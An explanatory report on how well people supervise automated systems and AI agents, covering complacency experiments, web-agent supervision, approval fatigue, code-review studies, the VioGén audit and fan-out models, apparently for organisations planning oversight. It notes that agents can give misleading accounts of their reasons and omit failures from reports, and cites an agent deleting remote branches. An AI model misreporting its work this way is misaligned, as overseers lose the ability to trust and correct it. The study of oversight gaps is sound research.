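| Group | Faults the software caught, of 16 per block | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
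| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 |

In the first ten minutes, people with constant software and people with variable software did not differ significantly. In all 11 later blocks, those with variable software caught significantly more of the faults left to them. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while people with constant software caught only about a third overall. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with constant software caught more faults than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with variable software.

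When people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. So the faults were easy enough to see, and half an hour of watching did not tire people out. A pointer that stays out of place for ten seconds is much harder to miss than one double step of the hand on Mackworth's clock.

People whose software varied in reliability had the same two manual tasks and still caught most of the faults, so the manual tasks alone did not cause the failure either. The poor results came from combining those tasks with software whose reliability never changed.

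#### What the result does and doesn't show

In this experiment, people whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose software missed two, so the results don't support the idea that people stop watching software because it is so reliable. Each of these groups had only about six members if the researchers divided people evenly, which could have been too few to show a real difference. But it clearly did matter whether the software's reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed impression of a device when they first encounter it and keep that impression if the device goes on behaving the same way.

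Another reason for caution is that people told to concentrate on the target and the fuel may have just followed instructions, and a missed gauge harmed nobody. A low detection rate shows complacency only if the person should have looked more often. The variable group is a useful benchmark because its members had the same instructions and did about as well on the other two tasks as the people with constant software. The variable group seems to have had enough attention to watch the gauges too, so the people with constant software probably also had enough.

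The effect was large enough to cancel out the advantage of better software. The 87.5% software caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block. If its users caught a third of the other two, about 14.7 faults were dealt with in time. The variable software missed more than twice as many, catching an average of 11.5, but if its users caught 80% of the other 4.5, the total was slightly higher, at about 15.1.

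### How attention moves away from the system

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such failures to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. In the flight simulation, the target drifts off as soon as the person neglects it, while the gauges seem to need no attention. Each time the person checks a gauge and finds it normal, they have slightly more reason to look elsewhere next time. If the software then misses a fault and the person misses it too, they get no feedback that would correct the habit.

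The nurse is in a similar position. A patient with his sleeve rolled up needs her now, and so does the queue behind him, while nothing prompts her to read the agent's log. If she skips it on a busy Monday and hears of no harm, she has less reason to open it on Tuesday, and she may stop supervising the agent without ever deciding to.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias, which they say includes missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, depends on similar processes. People sometimes don't look at the evidence, or look at it without taking it in, so a record of which pages the nurse opened wouldn't prove that she had checked them.

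The review found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also occurs in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings are fairly discouraging for an organisation that plans to rely on experience and training when it chooses someone to supervise an agent. Changing the work itself may still help, since the variable group's results suggest that people can monitor well under the right conditions.

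### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor has to notice when something is wrong, and may then have to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gave advice or made the choice itself. When the system failed, people who had left more of the decision to it took longer to decide for themselves.

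Recovery seems to have been slow partly because people had less situation awareness. Under full automation, they still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from working through a problem to watching a system do it. The slow recovery is therefore different from the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and could affect someone who had made the same decision by hand an hour earlier.

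If the clinic's agent stops working at 11 a.m., the nurse can read every message it has sent since 8 a.m., but she still has to work out which patients are waiting for a call and what the agent promised them.

#### More automation, worse failures

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the system worked and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. It also lowered their situation awareness and made performance worse when the system failed. Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

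The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do. An agent that sorts messages for the clinic's nurse would therefore be safer than one that also picks the reply. This is a rough guide because the experiments used different tasks and definitions of failure, and Onnasch and colleagues summarised the findings largely by statistical significance, which reveals little about the size of the losses.

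*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement matters for workplaces because most evidence for the trade-off comes from simplified tasks, and experienced staff with colleagues and procedures may recover from automation failures better than volunteers do.

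Short spells of automation may also be fairly harmless. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, software ran one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes before participants took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance afterwards. But participants had not followed the automated task closely. When asked later about small irregularities in how the software ran it, they reported 50% of those in tracking, 40% in the gauges and 25% in fuel management.

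### Watching an agent use the web

Most of this research is decades old and concerns pointers and dials. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise agents that click through websites. They built 16 mock sites for shopping, social media and video, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. On one site, the box for consenting to share personal data was ticked by default.

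Of the six agents tested without supervision, OpenAI's Operator did best. It avoided the dark pattern on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Then 22 people each did eight tasks by themselves and eight while watching a recording of Operator. They could pause the recording, let it run to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with its actions.

The table shows how often people avoided the dark pattern. It lists separately the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask.

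| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 sites | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show higher rates in ten tasks, the same perfect rate in four and lower rates in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person accounts for the drop in one of those two.

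Even the clear improvements don't show how well people supervised. Operator had avoided the dark pattern on 11 of the sites unsupervised, so the agent may account for much of the 98%. On the five sites where it had stopped to ask, supervisors avoided the pattern 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. They often did this by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the errand undone, and someone with forty errands to finish would not do it often.

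#### Following the agent's path

Supervisors' attention tended to follow the agent's actions. Four people said they had looked only at the product it selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the site and realised that the bags might be too small.

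People reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small for a study of 22 people, and part of it may be harmless. A false claim that a product is selling out can't affect the purchase if the agent has already chosen a different product. The rubbish bags are a better example of the danger, because nothing on the agent's path would have revealed that a larger size was available.

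The people supervising Operator had no other work to do, so the study did not test divided attention as the 1993 experiment did. In that experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly everything. Operator's supervisors did much worse, probably because they had no signal as clear as a pointer out of place. They had to judge whether a website or a choice was suspicious, and the relevant evidence could be in a part of the page the agent never visited.

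#### Two panels

The display also divided their attention. One panel showed Operator's plan in words, and the other showed what it was doing on the website. Eight people said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Some watched only the plan. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. One of them, for example, assumed it had picked the cheapest item.

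A supervisor who is working out what the agent is trying to do has less time to check whether the website is honest. Watching only the plan is easier, but the supervisor then depends on the agent to follow it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers also treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The researchers warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their reasons and leave failures out of their reports.

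The participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. However, they had only eight tasks to supervise and knew they were in a study. They also watched recordings, which made the work easier because they could pause them, but harder because they couldn't tell the agent to try a different product.

### How an inbox differs from a cockpit

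The experiments with gauges probably overstate one of the nurse's problems, because she doesn't need to watch continuously for two hours. In the experiments, a pointer returned to normal after ten seconds, and a driver supervising a self-driving car may have even less time, as in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. But the agent's messages stay in the log, so the nurse can read them between patients and go back to one that bothered her. If a booking for next month is wrong, it may make no difference whether she finds the error at ten o'clock or at four.

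In other respects her task is harder. The most reliable software in the 1993 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, while the clinic's agent misses two urgent messages a day. By that measure it is right about 99.5% of the time, far outside the range the researchers tested. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem at 99% or more, but their experiment couldn't show it. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, which gives some reason to agree with them.

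Checking a gauge takes a second, but to make sense of a reply to a patient, the nurse also needs the patient's message and record. If she needed 30 seconds for each reply, reading all 390 would take three and a quarter hours. She can't do this while giving injections, the way someone steering a simulated aircraft can glance at four dials. A supervisor with several agents can fall behind on several logs at once.

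Gauges also have a visible normal range. The agent's replies are polite and fluent whether or not they are right, so an unsafe reply looks much like the rest. A hotel confirmation looks the same whether or not the agent passed over a better room.

The two kinds of work are most alike in their lack of feedback. In the simulation, a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds and the person carried on steering. Cases missed at the clinic can leave just as little trace, so the nurse has no more reason to look than the day before.

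## How people approve actions and review finished work

If a clinic doubts that its nurse will open the agent's log, it can require the agent to get her permission before each action, or give her the finished work to review.

An approval prompt shows a supervisor a single action, such as a draft reply to a patient, while she can still stop it. If she later reviews everything the agent sent one patient that week, she may find that Monday's reply told him to stop a tablet and Thursday's told him to keep taking it. Each reply might have looked fine in its own prompt. But by the time she compares them, he has received both and may have acted on them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns that when people check a sample of past decisions, the harm may already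 have happened and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

People can review some finished work before it takes effect. A programmer can read an agent's code before releasing it, and a manager can read next month's rota before the staff see it. These are favourable conditions for a review because the reviewer sees the whole result and can still prevent harm.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic warns that approving so many prompts leads to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But users who read every prompt carefully would also accept most of them if most of the actions were fine, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure fatigue. More experienced users switch to automatic approval more often, and the rate also doesn't measure how carefully people supervise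 after they switch.

Extra prompts can weaken supervision by leaving less time for each one. Suppose the nurse has 40 minutes a day for approvals. With 40 prompts, she has a minute for each, which is enough to read the patient's message and look at the record. With 400, she has six seconds, which is barely enough to read the draft. Even if the extra 360 prompts are all about opening hours and directions to the car park, they take time away from the 40 that matter.

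Approving a draft is also easier than refusing it. The nurse can approve it with one click, but to refuse it she has to work out what is wrong and write a better reply while the patient waits. When she is behind, approving is the quickest way to clear the queue.

An approval prompt may not give even an attentive person enough information to judge the action. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) from a remote server. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted, so to catch the mistake, the user has to remember what she asked for and know what the branch contains.

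### An experiment with hidden defects

Reviewing finished work avoids the constant interruptions, but the reviewer has to know what to look for. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect in two and a silent defect in two. In every task, the code had to pass automatic checks before the participant handed it over. Visible defects made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem, while code with silent defects passed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

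In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate what each member of a club owed, but the code silently ignored refunds. Participants could have found this defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero. They could also edit the code and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

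They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing and retesting the code after finding the defect, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have been enough to find the defects they missed.

#### Where the checks went wrong

Few participants simply accepted the code. The researchers followed each of the 71 cases to see how far the person's checks got.

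| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, an example without a refund would have run correctly despite the defect. In another five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but didn't realise what it meant.

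An employer who measured review by activity could easily be misled. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Their eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the tasks where they fixed the defect from those where they missed it.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

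#### After a visible failure

Reviewers might check an agent's work more closely right after it makes an obvious mistake. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That one success may have made them relax again.

This is weak evidence, because the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the catch rate from 9% to 27%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty and did not appear equally often in each position. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average, but they still call the result suggestive. They also detected no lasting effect from a visible failure. Participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether they came before or after the visible failure in a round, although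 by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

Participants detected 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their solutions had done, and one said the results had made him suspect a trap. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often, in 54% of cases instead of 31%. Everyone received the results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

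#### Skill and difficulty

More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, organisations would do better to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work than for their experience with agents.

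The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people caught the missing refunds, but only 1 of 12 noticed that code meant to combine overlapping classes in the same room also combined a class ending at ten with one starting at ten.

Reviewers at work may do better than the experiment's participants because they know the project and have more to lose. One participant said he put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. But one in three tasks in the experiment had a silent defect, and where defects are much rarer, reviewers have less reason to expect one.

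### How developers supervise agents at work

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly at work. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), describes four forms of oversight.

- **A priori control** means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing files it must never delete.
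- **Co-planning** means agreeing on a design with the agent and breaking large jobs into small ones.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent work and stepping in if it goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

Much of the work of supervising an agent happens before it acts. A developer who blocks the deletion of a folder in advance doesn't need to watch for that mistake later. Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so it was easier to wait for the result.

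Developers discussed reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight, and many found it hard. They hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well. One developer who wanted a very small change, such as a different font size, spent "quite a bit of time" figuring out how the code worked. If reviewers asked the agent to correct something, it might also change other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again.

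The interviews show how some experienced users work, but not how common each practice is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers' answers fit the stages before, during and after the agent's work partly because the researchers asked about each stage.

### When a shortcut is reasonable

Many of the developers saved time by checking something simpler than the code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others treated code that passed tests as correct. Developers also skimmed summaries of the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know a subject well enough to judge. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that he thought it looked right.

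Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems fair, but a shortcut helps only with mistakes it can reveal.

#### Trusting the plan

Reading a plan is a good way to find out whether the agent has misunderstood the request. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the agent to move Dr Lee's Friday patients to Monday. If the plan mentions Dr Lee's Thursday patients, she can correct it before anybody receives a message. But if the plan is right and the agent then books two patients into the same slot, she would need to look at Monday's diary to find the mistake, because it won't appear in the plan.

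Trusting the plan is most reasonable when the main risk is a misunderstanding, or when a separate record makes it easy to see what the agent did. It is riskier in long tasks, where the agent has more chances to depart from the plan.

#### Trusting passed tests

How far a passed test should reassure a reviewer depends on how many defects the test would catch. Let d be the share of the agent's programs that have a defect and t the share of those defects that the tests detect. If correct programs always pass, the share of passing programs that still have a defect is

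d(1 − t) / [d(1 − t) + (1 − d)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of an agent's programs are defective.

| Defects the tests detect | Passing programs that are defective |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| None | 10% |

A developer with good tests may reasonably skip reading the code if a 1.1% chance of a defect is too small to justify the extra check. But if the tests can't detect defects, code that passes them is as likely to have a defect as it was before testing. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had this problem because the researchers had chosen silent defects that would pass the required checks.

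Developers in the interviews understood that tests can replace reading the code only if the tests are good. One said that if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured what the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. Skipping the code is harder to justify when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. If the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, it may write a test that expects the wrong balance, and the incorrect code will pass.

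How closely people review an agent's work also depends on the stakes. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes he needed only for a demonstration. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on his understanding of the code when they made decisions.

### Automation bias in review

Developers reviewing code can at least run it, but a doctor reviewing a diagnosis often has only the evidence, her own judgment and the system's recommendation. A wrong recommendation can change how she reads the evidence.

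The EDPS brief cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. These doctors could see the images and knew how to interpret them, so giving a reviewer access to the evidence doesn't ensure an independent judgment.

Explanations don't necessarily help people catch wrong recommendations. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. They chose less accurately when given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A simple explanation may make a recommendation seem better supported than it is.

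A reviewer may also follow a bad recommendation because it suits the organisation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI designed to reduce bias and some with an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reminding such reviewers to pay attention would probably change little, because they may have noticed the unfairness and accepted it.

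### What a high agreement rate can show

Organisations often know how frequently their reviewers agree with a system, because the software records it. The best-known example is VioGén, which Spanish police use when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the system calculates the risk of another attack, from "unappreciated" (negligible) to "extreme". The result determines how much police protection the woman receives. An external audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS cites in its brief as an example of possible overreliance. It says such a high rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge for themselves.

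*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data and relied on public records and on interviews and surveys with women, lawyers and a support group. The police have introduced a new version of the questionnaire since 2014, but Spanish officials have more recently given about the same rate, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report.

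Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is different from saying that officers left it unchanged in 95% of cases. If every officer changed one score in 20, officers would leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases, but none would have accepted every score.

#### Good and bad reviewers with the same rate

If the 95% figure is right, the system's score determines the level of protection in nearly all cases, and officers change it in about one case in 20. They can therefore have corrected the system's errors in at most that share of cases, but the figure doesn't show whether they changed the scores that needed changing.

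Suppose, with invented figures, that VioGén scores 1,000 cases and puts the risk too low in 50 of them.

| What officers do | Scores they raise | Errors they correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise exactly the 50 wrong scores | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| Raise 50 scores at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 95% |
| Never raise a score | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both groups of officers agree with the system 95% of the time, even though those in the first row are perfect reviewers and those in the second are almost useless. If the system had put the risk too low in 200 cases, the same agreement rate would mean that at least 150 of those errors remained.

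VioGén's rules make the figure harder to interpret. Eticas explains that officers could raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thought a score was too high had to keep it, and the case counted as agreement. Officers also fill in the questionnaire, so their judgment may affect the score before they see it. An officer who is worried about a woman might mark a doubtful indicator as present, receive a high score and have no reason to change it.

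A wrong answer on the questionnaire can distort both the system's score and the officer's judgment of that score. More than 80% of the 31 women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock just after an attack, and others found the questions ambiguous. If an officer records a wrong answer and believes it, she may well agree with the resulting score.

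Workload and pressure can raise agreement too. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their work. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help job seekers received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. High agreement in such an office would be weak evidence that the advisers thought the algorithm was right.

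#### Comparing scores with what happened

Outcomes provide evidence that is not available from agreement rates. The Star, citing Spain's Interior Ministry, reports that about 8% of women whom VioGén scored at negligible risk and 14% of those scored at low risk have reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had been scored at negligible or low risk.

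Despite these deaths, the scores seem to distinguish risk to some extent. About 13% of active cases in 2021 were scored above low risk, by Eticas' figures, compared with 44% of the reviewed killings. This comparison is rough because the killings happened over a longer period, and women with higher scores received more protection, which may have prevented some deaths.

The deaths also don't show how many of the 55 scores an attentive officer would have raised, since some of these women may have had no warning signs recognisable at the time. To find out what officers add, an auditor would need to know how often they raised scores that were too low and how often they raised scores that were already right. It would also help if officers recorded their own assessment before seeing the score, which the EDPS suggests auditors consider. The auditor could then count how often an officer initially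 rated the risk higher than the system's score but then accepted that score.

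## How many agents one person can supervise

The invented clinic's agent calls on its nurse only ten times a day, so her employer may wonder whether she could supervise the agents of several clinics. Robotics researchers have studied a similar question for more than twenty years. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

### The fan-out formula

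Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from what happens when an operator ignores a robot. It may work well for a while and then, for example, reach an obstacle and stop. The time before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum is its neglect time, NT. The operator then spends some time, IT, getting it going again. Each robot therefore takes up IT / (NT + IT) of her time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

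fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its supervisor's time. While one agent works, she can help four others, so she can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents.

The supervisor could handle at most five agents, and only if she were busy every minute of the day and each agent needed her just as she finished with the one before.

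### Waiting and switching

If two agents need help at the same time, one has to wait. The supervisor also needs time to recall what each agent was doing. Suppose an agent waits 2 minutes on average and she takes 1 minute to recover the context. If we count both as part of the intervention, it lasts 6 minutes instead of 3, and the number of agents she can supervise falls from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) examined how delays affect the number of drones one operator can control. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) explain in their slides on the study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, that a drone may wait while the operator solves its problem, while she deals with other drones, or until she responds to a new situation. Including these waits lowered the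 predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. These figures come from a simulation and don't measure how many drones people actually controlled.

A supervisor who switches to an agent needs time to recover the context, and this matters most when the intervention is short. An extra minute adds a third to a 3-minute intervention but triples the length of a 30-second approval. If the agent interrupts other work, the supervisor has to recover the context of that work when she returns to it, just as a nurse who stops halfway through preparing a vaccine has to check where she was.

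The waits get longer as the number of agents grows. The next table applies a standard queueing formula to the invented example, assuming that each agent runs for an average of 12 minutes and needs an average of 4 minutes of the supervisor's time, including the minute to recover the context, and that both times vary at random, following exponential distributions.

| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for her | Agents working at any moment |
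|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | None | 0.8 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 2.7 |
| 8 | 99% | 16.3 minutes | 3.0 |

Going from five agents to eight adds very little work, because the extra agents spend most of their time in the queue.

Olsen and Goodrich call this levelling off a performance plateau and suggest finding the fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving. They also note that each robot takes more effort as the number grows, because the operator has more to remember. The table leaves this out, so the real plateau could come with fewer robots than it shows.

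### When a higher number means worse supervision

A supervisor can oversee more agents by spending less time on each check. In the simple version of the example, without waits or switching, cutting each check from 3 minutes to 1 raises the number of agents from 5 to 13. Suppose that one piece of work in ten has a serious error, and that she catches 60% of these errors in a 3-minute check but only 20% in a 1-minute check.

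| Time per check | Agents | Pieces checked per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 1 minute | 13 | 60 | 4.8 |

She gets through three times as much work but misses six times as many errors. A manager who looked only at the number of agents would think she had become much more productive.

Neglect time can be misleading too. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can go longer without attention simply because it moves more slowly. They also found that users often step in before a robot detects a problem, and that users who don't trust the robot step in much sooner. By the same logic, an agent's neglect time will look longer if its supervisor trusts it too much.

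The formula is least useful when errors are hard to see. A robot that stops at an obstacle visibly needs help, but one that is moving quickly towards its target may be heading into a dead end. The clinic's agent can also fail without any visible sign. Over an eight-hour day, it escalates a message every 48 minutes on average. If the nurse spends 3 minutes on each, the formula gives 45/3 + 1 = 16 agents. But each agent also misses two urgent messages a day, so 16 agents would miss 32 that never reach her queue.

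If she also read all 390 of an agent's other replies, at 30 seconds each, each agent would take 225 minutes of her day, and she could supervise only two. With between two and 16 agents, she would have to choose which logs to read. Foster therefore describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention.

### Experiments with several robots

Measured fan-outs vary widely with the robot and the task. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) puts the fan-out at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, equivalent to the robot taking up about 43% and 60% of a person's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the plateau came at about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, in which people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. Its own results suggest that some tasks have no plateau.

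Commanding agents as a group can increase the number one person can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, and explains that sending one command to several robots reduces the time spent on each. A supervisor could likewise send one instruction about a new vaccination policy to the agents at six clinics, but she would have to answer six patients with different symptoms separately.

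Sharing one operator among several robots can save a lot of the operator's time, with some loss of performance. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested this twice by having a person guide robots through 20 cluttered scenes, either one at a time or four at a time. Guiding four at a time cut the maximum operator time for the 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often.

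More capable robots may need very little help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with a single robot that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. Even at the highest figure, one operator could supervise about 32 robots if no two ever needed help at the same time. However, nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper notes that these averages don't rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits.

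People don't necessarily dislike handling more robots. *From One to Many* (2024) linked larger groups of active robots to higher mental load and more emotional arousal, but also to a stronger sense of flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task. An operator could enjoy the work and still overlook things. Of these results, the lower success rate with four robots comes closest to showing what a busy operator misses. A more direct test would plant faults, as the 1993 flight simulation study of complacency did, and vary the number of systems.

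### Code review after output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

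By April 2026, the 564 developers with at least three active months were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI accounts for only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised developers' output by a factor of 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

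| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had been reading as closely as before, we would expect their comments to increase with the number of pull requests, though some silent approvals may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Reviewers kept the right to refuse but probably decided with less information, as in Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded managers.

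The falling percentage of pull requests reviewed by humans also understates the change, because the total grew. If 11% had no human review in early 2025 and 32% of 3.1 times as many had none by the end of the period, the number without one grew about ninefold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers weren't singling out AI's work for less attention. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate.

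Waiting times rose as well. Before volume increased, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

AI-written code may also take more effort to review. After the company set its goal, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion, though some of the extra time could have been spent waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al., however, found no difference in the number of rounds.

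The study also found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Some of the lost human review may therefore have contributed little, or the automated reviews may have made up for it. However, these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which make it a favourable case for AI.

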